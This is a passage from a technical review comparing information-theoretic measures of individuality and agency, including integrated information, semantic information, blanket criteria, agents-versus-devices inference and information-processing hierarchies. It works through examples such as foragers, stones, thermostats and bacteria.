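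The researchers split the networks into equal halves for every measure, so the choice of split can't explain the differences. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) examines the formulas instead. It works out whether each of four measures (whole minus parts, synergy, geometric and causal density) would be positive, negative or zero in hypothetical systems that each contain only one kind of information flow. The four measures combine different kinds of flow, so they would disagree even with perfect data.

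This matters for anyone who uses such a measure as a substitute for Φ in recordings of real systems. Barrett and colleagues call these measures proxies for Φ rather than approximations to it. Nobody can put a limit on how far a proxy might be from Φ, whereas engineers who plot a rocket's course with Newton's theory of gravity, as an approximation to Einstein's, can limit the error.

### Newer comparisons

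*Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) found that successive versions of IIT also disagree. Griffith calculated how strongly pairs of units are integrated with respect to their causes, using four versions of the theory and a new measure based on synergy. The columns use different units of measurement, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Pair of units | 2008 | 2014 | 2023 | 2025 | Synergy |
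|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two isolated memories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two units that swap states | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Two XOR gates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| AND gate and OR gate | 0.88 | 1.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

*Source: Griffith.*

The swap scores highly in IIT 4.0 (the 2023 column) but has no synergy, because each unit takes its next state from a single source. Griffith argues that two brain hemispheres that merely copied their states back and forth wouldn't share one experience. For defining a boundary, though, dependence between units seems at least as relevant as synergy, since neither unit in the swap could produce its next state without the other. IIT 4.0 and the synergy measure ranked a set of four three-unit networks in exactly opposite orders.

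The 2025 column contains only zeros because that version gives zero to every deterministic system by design. Albantakis's 97 agents are all deterministic, so the 2025 version would probably give zero to all of them and remove the contrast between networks with and without loops.

*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) compares measures on agents that learn during their lives. The agents move around a racetrack and try not to touch the walls. Each one builds a model that predicts its observations from two, three or four hidden on/off variables, and the paper measures integration within that model. It uses 1,000 agents of each size, run for 50,000 steps.

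The measures from IIT 3.0 and 4.0 correlated more with each other than with a simpler measure of how much each variable depends on the others. The values were on very different scales. Langer and colleagues find even a weak correlation surprising because the measures work so differently. The simpler measure was much more closely related to how well the agents predicted their observations. In the largest models, better prediction was associated with a higher score on the simpler measure, but only weakly with IIT 4.0 scores.

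Neither good prediction nor integration guaranteed success at the task. For all three sizes, an agent's prediction error had almost no correlation with how well it avoided the walls. A few agents predicted their observations very well while spending nearly all their time stuck against a wall, where there may have been little to predict.

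## Does a system use its information to stay in existence?

Some of the racetrack agents predicted their observations very well while stuck against a wall. The measures described so far can't show that this did the agents no good, because they count information or influence regardless of its effect on the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a measure of semantic information, which they define as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep itself in existence.

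### Scrambling a forager's memory

The basic calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a partition into system and environment, the probabilities of their starting states, and a time span τ.
2. Let both run for that time and calculate the system's viability, a number for how well it has kept itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of its final state, V = −H(S(τ)).
3. Run them again from a scrambled start. Each side's states keep their own probabilities but no longer depend on the other side, so p(s,e) becomes p(s) × p(e). The rules by which the two sides change stay the same.
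4. Subtract the second viability from the first. The difference is the value of information.

Entropy is used because there are far more ways to be dead than alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have around 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements for every one that makes a living cell. If the probability of a system's state is spread over a large share of its possible arrangements, the system is very unlikely to be alive.

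Suppose food is equally likely to be at site A or site B, and a forager remembers which one has it. The forager walks there on the first day and stays. It starves within five days if it doesn't eat and lives for ten if it does. After a week, it is alive at A, alive at B, or dead, and a dead forager is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states of decay.

With its memory intact, the forager always eats. After a week it is equally likely to be at A or B, so its entropy is 1 bit and its viability is −1. After scrambling, the memory matches the food only half the time, so the forager is dead with probability 1/2 and alive at A or B with probability 1/4 each. The uncertainty over these three outcomes contributes 1.5 bits of entropy. The uncertainty over the state of decay is 10 bits if the forager is dead, which adds 5 bits on average. The total entropy is 6.5 bits, so viability falls to −6.5,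 and the value of the forager's information is the difference, 5.5 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert divide this value by the information the two sides shared at the start and call the result, here 5.5, the thermodynamic multiplier. The minimum work needed to acquire 1 bit could instead have lowered the system's entropy by 1 bit. A multiplier above 1 therefore means that the information benefits the system more than using that minimum work to lower its entropy directly would have.

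### Which bits matter

If the forager also carried 1,000 bits about its surroundings that had no effect on its survival, it would share 1,001 bits with its environment, but their value would still be 5.5 bits. To find which bits matter, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use partial scrambling, which merges some states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that scrambling can leave without changing viability, which is 1 bit here. Semantic efficiency is the fraction of the mutual information that is semantic, about 0.1% for this forager.

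Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a forager that starts in the middle of a row of five locations and knows which one holds food, which gives it 2.32 bits of information. It can eat from an adjacent location, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle ones. Merging those three leaves 1.37 bits, all of them semantic, so the efficiency is about 59%. The value of the information is 22.1 bits, but this depends on their assumption that a dead forager has an entropy of 100 bits.

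Kolchinsky and Wolpert then made the forager walk away from the food. It still had 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information fell to −13.7 bits. They consider negative values an advantage of the theory, because they allow for information that misleads a system. But negative values also mean that the amount of semantic information can't distinguish a system that feeds itself from one that starves itself. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, similarly show that having information doesn't guarantee success, using pairs of controllers with identical information profiles but opposite results on the same task. They prove that success does require information when challenges are unpredictable and need different responses, and when nothing else can guide the output.

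There may also be no single answer to which bits are semantic. If a forager remembers two sites with food but has time to visit only one, either memory is enough, so an investigator could scramble either one without reducing the forager's chance of survival.

### Remembering and looking

The forager's bit is *stored* semantic information, which a system has at the start; it gains *observed* semantic information during the interaction. If the forager starts without knowing where the food is and looks for it on the first day, it has no stored semantic information but gains 1 bit of observed semantic information. To scramble the observed information, an investigator leaves the starting state alone and changes how the forager responds to its surroundings, so that it sees food at A or B at random. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give a bird that remembers where it hid food as an example of relying on stored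 information, and a bacterium that follows a chemical trail as an example of relying on observed information.

Observed semantic information is the part of the transfer entropy that affects viability. At each step, the transfer entropy is I(S';E|S), which equals environmental determination, nC. An informationally closed system therefore has no observed semantic information. Under the closure criterion, dependence on the environment counts as a lack of autonomy, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat some of it as evidence of agency.

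Their measures are also asymmetric, unlike the Markov blanket condition, because they depend on the viability of the system and not that of its environment. A bacterium can have semantic information about the solution it swims in without the solution having any about the bacterium.

### Stones and storms

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use thought experiments to contrast the bird with a stone and a hurricane. If someone swapped stones between fields, about as many would crumble over the next year as before, so the value of a stone's information is very low. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air, but hurricanes moved to other places with warm seas and cold air would be in much the same condition an hour later. Birds moved to random places in the forest would be unable to find their food and more likely to die within a year.

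Whether stones use their information to stay in existence depends on which stones are in the sample and where they lie. Suppose half are rock salt in deserts and half are granite in rivers. Swapping their locations at random puts half of the salt in rivers, where it dissolves into any of 1,024 equally likely arrangements.

| Case (all figures in bits) | Entropy, correlations intact | Entropy, scrambled | Value of information |
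|---|---|---|---|
| Forager that goes to the remembered site | 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Forager that avoids the remembered site | 10 | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| Red and grey granite, each on soil of its own colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rock salt in deserts, granite in rivers | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The salt gets a positive value even though it does nothing with its information. It lies in deserts because salt elsewhere has dissolved. Observed semantic information avoids this mistake. A stone's location can be inferred from its composition, so knowing its surroundings doesn't improve a prediction of its next state, and the score is 0. But for the same reason, the observed measure also gives 0 to the forager that starts with a perfect memory.

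### Searching for agents

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that agency comes in degrees, and that a system is more of an autonomous agent the more semantic information it has. An investigator could look for agents by trying different partitions, scales, time spans and starting probabilities and keeping the ones that score highest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave this search to future work, along with the choice of score, which could be the value of information, its amount or the thermodynamic multiplier.

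The two-site forager gives some idea of what a search would find. If the system leaves out the forager's memory, the value of information drops to 0, because the rest of its body shares no information with the food. It also drops to 0 if the system includes the food, because the correlation is then inside the system and scrambling doesn't affect it. The highest score therefore comes from a boundary between the forager and its food. This improves on Krakauer and colleagues' test, which counted a tank as part of the gauge that measured it.

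Adding the resting coin to the forager leaves the value unchanged, so the search can't determine whether to include the coin. But adding a second forager, with its own food on another continent, doubles the value to 11 bits and the amount to 2 bits. A search for the highest value or amount would therefore combine all the foragers in the world into one agent. The multiplier stays at 5.5 however many foragers the system includes, so it favours neither combining them nor separating them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also assume that the partition stays fixed over the whole time span, and leave growing systems to later work.

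### Resource-gathering agents

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a more realistic forager. The forager moves at constant speed across a square field with about 1,000 pieces of food, which appear and decay at random. It burns fuel steadily and dies when its tank is empty. Each piece of food refills a tenth of the tank. The forager detects food up to four units away, turns towards the nearest piece and collects anything within one unit.

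The researchers measured the agent's viability by its expected lifetime. They scrambled its information by adding a random error to the direction it took towards food. At noise level η, the error can be any angle up to η × 180° to either side, and each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits about the food's direction. They simulated 10,000 agents at each of 200 noise levels.

Lifetimes hardly changed until the largest possible error reached about 14.5°, and beyond that they fell sharply. With smaller errors, an agent that sets off from four units away still passes within one unit of the food and collects it. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the semantic threshold and derive a formula for it, where r is the collecting distance and R the detection distance:

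threshold = log₂(π / arcsin(r/R))

For this agent the threshold is about 3.6 bits, and each bit made the most difference to lifetime near that point.

The threshold stayed the same at six speeds and with four search strategies, including a random walk. This is not very surprising, because agents with any of these strategies head straight for food once they detect it. The formula gives the accuracy needed to hit a target of a certain size from a certain distance, and it would apply equally to a homing missile. The 3.6 bits are semantic only because of a separate finding that agents with less information die sooner.

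The original definition doesn't give 3.6 bits, because it requires viability to stay exactly the same, and even small errors make the agent travel slightly further to its food. The researchers' formula implies that errors just below the threshold shorten its life by at most about 4%. If even that loss counts, all of the agent's directional information is semantic, and a perfect sensor provides an infinite amount. An investigator therefore has to decide how small a loss to ignore.

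The value of the information also depends on how easy food is to find. The agents start with half a tank of fuel. In the main simulations, an agent with a useless sensor lives on average 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts, compared with 0.5 times if it never eats. If it moved 2.5 times as fast, it would run into food by chance as fast as it burned fuel, and could survive indefinitely without knowing where food was. If agency depends on semantic information, a bacterium could be less of an agent where nutrients are plentiful than where they are scarce.

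### A planet of daisies

*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) applies part of the theory to a whole biosphere. In the classic Daisy World model, black daisies warm a planet by absorbing sunlight and white ones cool it by reflecting sunlight. As the star brightens, the balance between them shifts, which keeps the temperature suitable for both. The new version adds random changes in the star's brightness. The system is the area covered by each kind of daisy, and the environment is the temperature and the starlight. Viability is the average share of the habitable area that daisies cover.

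Most of the simulations fell into two clusters, one with low viability and little information shared between daisies and environment, and one with high viability and much more shared information. Viability rose sharply at around 2.5 and 3.5 bits of shared information. The exact figures depend on how the researchers binned continuous quantities, which limited the shared information to about 4.64 bits. They also omitted the scrambling step, because calculating every possible intervention was infeasible, so they don't claim there is a strict semantic threshold. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), a perspective co-written by Kolchinsky, nevertheless lists Daisy World among the models where researchers have identified such thresholds.

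Without scrambling, the clusters are weak evidence that daisies need their information. On a planet where the daisies have died out, the area they cover is always zero, and a quantity that never varies can't share information with anything. The low-viability cluster would therefore have little shared information even if living daisies didn't use theirs.

The researchers' only intervention was to simulate the planet without daisies. In runs where daisies covered more than 70% of the habitable area, temperature and starlight usually shared less information than they did on the lifeless planet. This shows that the daisies regulate their environment, but it doesn't show how much their survival depends on information about it.

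### What counts as staying in existence?

A dead system can have low entropy. Suppose the two-site forager lives somewhere so cold that every dead forager freezes into the same state. A forager that avoids its food always ends up frozen, so its entropy is 0. Scrambling its memory saves its life half the time and raises its entropy to 1.5 bits, so the information that kills it has a value of +1.5 bits. The information that leads a forager to its food has a value of only 0.5 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that a system can have low entropy without being viable. They also accept that it can have low entropy without remaining the same kind of thing, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy.

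One alternative that Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss is the probability that the system is in a set of viable states. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) adopts this measure. With it, scrambling lowers the successful forager's viability from 1 to 0.5, regardless of what happens to dead bodies. But the investigator has to know which states are viable, which they say is extremely hard to work out even for *E. coli*. Another option is distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, but many systems that exchange energy with their surroundings have no equilibrium to measure from.

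Some researchers have moved further from survival as the criterion. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) includes a version in which viability decreases as the system expends more work. *Exploring Information and Communication Theories for Synthetic Cell Research* provisionally replaces existence with performing operations significant to the observer, because current synthetic cells don't maintain themselves.

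Kolchinsky and Wolpert wrote in 2018 that the scientist chooses the viability function, although deriving it from the dynamics of the system and its environment might be possible in principle. Bartlett and colleagues instead describe the function as an emergent property of those dynamics. The applications so far fit the 2018 description better, since researchers chose lifetime as the viability function for the forager and area for the daisies.

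The observer also chooses the time span, and this choice can determine the whole result. On day three, the two-site forager is still alive whether or not its memory is right, so its information has no value. After a week the value is 5.5 bits. After two weeks every forager has starved, and the value is 0. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's forager starves after five steps without food, and they measured its viability at step five. They advise choosing a span over which information can affect survival, which for humans could be from a tenth of a second to a century. Using expected lifetime, as in the study of resource-gathering agents, avoids the need to pick a particular moment.

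A more basic objection is that organisms use information for things other than their own survival. A Pacific salmon finds its way back to the river where it hatched, spawns and dies. If scrambling its sense of direction kept it alive at sea for another year, its information would have negative value, and one of its most important abilities would count as a malfunction under the theory.

Bartlett and colleagues discuss a related measure, the fitness value of information, which is based on a population's growth instead of an individual's survival. For example, suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a plant can produce seeds suited to either, but only seeds that match the year survive. Without a forecast, the plant's best strategy is to produce half of each. A perfect forecast provides 1 bit and doubles the number of survivors every year. This measure would give the salmon's sense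 of direction a positive value, but it applies to populations that reproduce, so it can't replace viability for a single organism or a machine.

*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) replaces viability with future causal influence. An investigator still scrambles information, but then compares how the whole system develops with and without the scrambling. This measure can account for influential people's ideas, which matter beyond their effect on anyone's survival. But information can greatly affect the world without benefiting the system that has it, so the measure loses the connection to the system's own interests that distinguished Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory from earlier ones.

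## Which criteria separate agents from things that merely persist?

The value of information for survival can usually be used to distinguish a bacterium from a stone. Most of the other criteria don't include survival, and five cases show how much this matters: a stone, a clock, a whirlpool, a thermostat and a bacterium. Hardly anyone would call the stone an agent, while Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium swimming towards food as one. The clock, the whirlpool and the thermostat each have some property that the stone lacks.

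### The same five cases on every measure

To keep the calculations short, suppose an investigator describes each thing by one variable with two possible states and records it at regular intervals:

- **Stone:** which of two faces is up. The stone has a 1% chance of turning over at each step.
- **Clock:** whether the pendulum is on the left or the right. It changes sides at every step.
- **Whirlpool:** whether there is one below a sluice gate. There is if the gate was open one step earlier. The gate is open half the time and has a 10% chance of changing at each step.
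- **Thermostat:** whether the room is at the right temperature. The thermostat corrects every disturbance before the next reading, so the room always is.
- **Bacterium:** either its internal acidity, which it keeps normal just as reliably, or which of two variants of a gene it carries. Half the population has each variant, and the gene doesn't mutate during the run.

The rows for blankets and for the value of information apply to each thing as a whole, and the other rows apply to the recorded variable.

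| Criterion | Stone | Clock | Whirlpool | Thermostat | Bacterium (acidity) | Bacterium (gene) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal blanket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-prediction, A* | 0.92 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Environment-conditioned autonomy, A | 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental determination, nC | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
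| NTIC | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-prediction under intervention, Â | 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local integration over two steps | 0.99 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| System integrated information, φs | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of information for survival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |

Knowing which face of the stone is up leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the next reading, so A* is 0.92 bits. The room's temperature has an A* of 0 because it never varies. The stone therefore scores higher on self-prediction than a perfect thermostat, and higher than the bacterium if the investigator happens to record acidity.

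In every row but the last, the bacterium's gene scores the same as the clock, and the bacterium's acidity scores the same as the thermostat. On these measures, the choice of variable matters more than whether the thing is alive. Some of the criteria would work better if more variables were recorded. For example, integrated information can pick out a network of proteins that regulate one another, which a stone doesn't have, but it also gives a high score to an idle grid of logic gates.

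The last row gives the expected answer only because it measures viability by survival. Suppose an investigator instead measures viability by the negative entropy of the room's temperature, and the weather is equally likely to be cold or mild each hour. If the heater comes on at random, the room is at the right temperature half the time, too hot a quarter of the time and too cold a quarter of the time. The temperature's entropy rises from 0 to 1.5 bits, so the thermostat's information has a value of 1.5 bits, even though an uncomfortable room doesn't harm the thermostat.

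### Does robustness make the difference?

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures need a supplement, which they call the robustness requirement. They write that individuality in adaptive systems often seems to go with homeostasis, meaning mechanisms that monitor internal states and keep deviations small. In their view, this self-preserving quality makes it possible to usefully distinguish biological from physical phenomena. An investigator would therefore have to specify the mechanism that produces the measurements as well as analyse the measurements.

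This is a reasonable reply, but homeostasis works against self-prediction, as it did in the self-repairing membrane. Suppose a disturbance moves a room away from the right temperature in 10% of hours. The room's A* is 0.57 bits if its thermostat corrects a wrong temperature 5% of the time, but 0.09 bits if it does so 50% of the time.

Krakauer and colleagues also mention error correction, which has the opposite effect when it protects a difference between individuals. Suppose a device stores one bit in three copies, each with a 1% chance of flipping at every step, and then restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. The stored bit changes about three times in 10,000 steps, and its A* is 0.996 bits, compared with 0.92 for the stone. But the clock scores 1 without correcting anything. None of the three measures of individuality tests whether a system repairs itself, because an experimenter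 would have to damage the system slightly and see whether it recovers.

### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Their full definition describes a kind of organisation that would meet all three.

To be an individual, a system must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and helps to keep at least one other going. A process isolated from the network would tend to run down. The network's environment consists of the things outside it that affect it and that it affects. This rule for membership doesn't rely on an observer's purposes. A food supply, for instance, isn't part of a bacterium because the food doesn't depend on the bacterium in return.

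Interactional asymmetry was harder to define. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered whether an agent is whichever side provides the energy. A cell that pumps ions across its membrane does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and steers with slight movements of its wings. They also considered statistical measures of influence, including Seth's, but noted that these typically assume stable statistics and only weak nonlinearity. They settled on modulation, which means that the system changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment:

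change in S = F(S,E), under conditions Q

change in E = G(S,E), under conditions Q

change in p = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The asymmetry comes from the third, which applies only at certain times and typically has no counterpart on the environment's side.

Environmental determination can miss this kind of control. Suppose a cell has a channel that is open half the time, and a chemical outside is equally likely to be present or absent. The environment provides 1 bit of information about whether the chemical will be inside at the next step when the channel is open, and none when it is shut. The measure nC averages these to 0.5 bits, so it doesn't show that the cell's own state determines how much the environment can affect it.

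The normativity condition requires the system to modulate the interaction in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes. A bacterium can fail to find food, and will then fall apart, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that in systems like the bacterium, norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. The norm doesn't have to be biological survival. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for agents whose self-maintaining processes are habits or patterns of brain activity, as long as the norm arises from the system's own organisation.

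Of the five cases, only the bacterium meets every condition. The stone has no network of processes to maintain. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* gives a vortex as the usual example of organisational closure, where the interactions among a thing's parts produce its form. But a whirlpool doesn't adjust its dependence on the current, and the paper says autonomous agency also needs an internal goal. The thermostat adjusts how the room exchanges heat, but its owner chooses the temperature, and keeping the room warm doesn't maintain the thermostat.

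In a running pendulum clock, the motions of the pendulum and the escapement seem to meet the requirement of mutual dependence, if it is read literally. The escapement pushes the pendulum and the pendulum releases the escapement, and either motion would stop without the other. This makes the clock a harder case than Barandiaran and colleagues suggest when they say that what belongs to a clock depends on an observer who wants to tell the time. The clock still isn't an agent, because it doesn't modulate its interaction with its surroundings to keep itself going.

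The information-theoretic criteria supply parts of these conditions:

- **Individuality:** Local integration and φs can identify variables that belong together, and a Markov blanket can separate them from the rest once someone has proposed an inside. None of these tests whether the parts maintain one another. Beer's analysis of the glider comes closest to that.
- **Asymmetry:** Transfer entropy, Â and the share of actions caused by hidden units all bear on this condition, but a Parkinson's tremor could score well on every one of them.
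- **Normativity:** Only semantic information includes a standard of success, and in practice the investigator has usually chosen it.

### Can a moving boundary measure agency?

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia tried to measure individuality and asymmetry together. They argue against fixing an agent's boundary first and then asking how the agent controls its interactions, because the boundary may shift as the agent engages with different parts of its surroundings.

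Their model has a sensor, a motor and an environment, each with two states. The environment influences the sensor, the sensor influences the motor, and the motor influences the environment. An extra connection lets the motor influence the sensor directly. When that connection is strong, the sensor and motor have a higher Φ than all three units together, so the boundary lies around the agent. When it is weak, the whole loop has the higher Φ. At a strength of about 1.1, which of the two has the higher Φ changes as the units change state.

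Aguilera and colleagues propose this back-and-forth as a measure of agency. If D is the agent's Φ minus the Φ of the whole loop, then:

agency = (average size of D, ignoring its sign) − (size of the average of D)

If D is always 0.1, both terms are 0.1 and the score is 0. If D is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the first term is 0.1, the second is 0, and the score is 0.1.

They then evolved agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, with a one-in-32 chance at each step that the light would switch squares. When the task was not trivial, the successful agents were close to a similar transition. This suggests that a shifting boundary can accompany useful behaviour. However, the first model also scored above zero with no task and nothing to gain or lose, so the measure includes a version of asymmetry but no norm.

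### How free-energy theorists grade systems

The free-energy theorists Kirchhoff and colleagues say that two pendulum clocks on a shared beam perform "mere active inference", because the pendulums respond only to present influences, whereas organisms perform "adaptive active inference". An organism has a model with temporal depth, which covers the likely results of different actions, and it chooses the action it expects to leave it least surprised.

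Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam. With adaptive active inference, they would look for beams whose slight movements showed that another pendulum was hanging there. A more natural example is an animal that can't swim and so stays away from a riverbank. It can't observe what would happen in the water without going in, so it has to act on what it expects would happen.

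The riverbank example also shows why temporal depth is hard to detect. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that natural selection could give the animal a prior belief that creatures like it aren't found in water. But selection could instead give it a reflex to turn back at the sight of water, and an observer would see the same behaviour. Kirchhoff and colleagues don't provide a measure that would distinguish the belief from the reflex.

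The bacterium is a difficult case for this distinction. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that biological systems must have models with temporal depth. But Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a bacterium senses a chemical gradient only as a quantity that rises and falls. It has no access to its own movement through space. It can find food by changing how it swims when the concentration changes, and it isn't clear that this requires comparing possible futures.

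The pendulums and the animal both have blankets but differ in the models theorists attribute to them, so temporal depth isn't really a blanket criterion. Kirchhoff and colleagues try to connect temporal depth to blankets by arguing that nested blankets make deep models possible. But a crate of clocks also contains nested blankets, so nesting can't be sufficient for a deep model.

Friston and colleagues later classified systems with blankets, which they call particles. Active particles have active states, which inert particles lack. In a "strange" particle, the active states don't influence the internal states directly, so the particle can register its own actions only through its senses. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange particles behave as though they infer their own actions, which gives them apparent agency.

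This is closer to a blanket criterion because it depends on which parts of the blanket influence the interior. It may still be too broad, since a thermostat seems to qualify when judged by its wiring alone. Its heater affects the control circuit only by warming the room and changing the thermometer's reading.

### Agent or device?

If behaviour doesn't reveal whether a system has a model of the future, we can ask whether it is useful to describe the system as though it had one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, we predict what it will do from its composition and the laws of physics.

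Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between these stances into a calculation. A "device" description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer considers many descriptions of each kind, finds the average probability that each kind gives to the observed behaviour, and starts with equal odds:

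P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A physical description predicts a stone's motion better than a goal does, because "wanting" to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola on the way. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays the board game Go is much simpler to describe as wanting to win than by listing its weights, even if it only reacts to the current position.

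Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had one goal for each balloon. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it.

| What the triangle does | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
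| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

*Source: calculated from results in Orseau and colleagues.*

The indirect route counts as stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because its balloon was much harder to reach. The random walk fits both kinds of description badly, but the method allows only those two.

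The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent when the agent descriptions allowed goals to change, but about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device when they didn't. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. They also assume that someone has already identified the system, so their method doesn't help to find its boundary. The method doesn't require the goal to matter to the system either, so the triangle can count as an agent even though reaching a balloon does nothing for it.

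### When can a state count as a belief?

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) examine a system's internal states instead of asking which description best predicts the system. Their interpretation map assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for something hidden in the outside world. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the system's state, the new state's belief is the one Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief and that input.

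One of their examples is a machine that tracks coin tosses by storing only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An investigator can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the tosses. Suppose one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other a third of the time. Each extra head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin, so a stored value of 3 means odds of 8 to 1. If the next toss is tails, Bayes' rule halves the odds to 4 to 1, and the stored value falls to 2, which stands for exactly those odds.

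The same machine has other consistent interpretations. If the coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time, each extra head multiplies the odds in favor of the first coin by nine. A stored value of 1 then stands for 90% confidence in the first coin, instead of 67%. Virgo and colleagues say the machine's dynamics can't determine which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether a wider context could, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for.

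Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn about. A machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible under a given input. This rules out the stone, because either face can follow either face. The clock does have a non-trivial interpretation, because its pendulum could stand for beliefs about a world that alternates between two states. A finite model of a bacterium might not have one if random noise could take it from any state to any other. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar rules could cover approximate reasoning, which would suit organisms better.

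Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the idea from beliefs to goals. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which a decision-maker can't see the full state of the world and chooses actions to earn rewards. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation under which it updates its beliefs correctly and always acts optimally for some POMDP.

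The beliefs must be consistent but don't have to be true. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with Friston's theory, which derives the system's model from its actual environment, so the model can't be mistaken. Allowing for mistakes is an advantage, since real agents make them. But it also means that agency doesn't depend on what happens to the system, so a bacterium that swam towards a poison could count as an agent under the same interpretation as one that swam towards food.

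The definition also seems to count a stone as an agent. If every action earns the same reward, then doing the same thing forever is optimal, and the stone needs only the trivial belief. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one example of what a formal definition could look like. An investigator could reasonably ignore such empty problems, but would still need a rule for deciding which interpretations are worth having. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished in principle, since a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

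### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that making agency relative to an observer turns it into a property of the observer's perspective. They also think that behaviour is a poor guide to what a system can do, since a good poker player can lose through bad luck. They therefore look at how a system transforms its inputs, and propose three classes:

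- **Class I** systems have no memory. The output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise, and the factor never depends on the input.
- **Class II** systems have internal states that carry traces of past inputs, but follow a fixed rule.
- **Class III** systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done.

In symbols, with I for the input, R for the output and T for the rule:

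Class II: R = T(I) + noise

Class III: R = T(I) + noise, then new T = G(old T, R)

Kagan and colleagues argue that Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency. They simulated one device from each class. The first was a switch that they describe as a thermostat. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The third was a memristor that also adjusted its sensitivity according to its recent activity.

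When each device's output was plotted against a repeating input, the switch produced fixed straight lines, the ordinary memristor retraced the same loop, and the adaptive memristor produced a loop that gradually moved. The measured delay between changes in the input and the output was zero for the switch, constant for the ordinary memristor and growing for the adaptive memristor. The tests could therefore detect memory and adaptation in these three devices without any assumption about goals.

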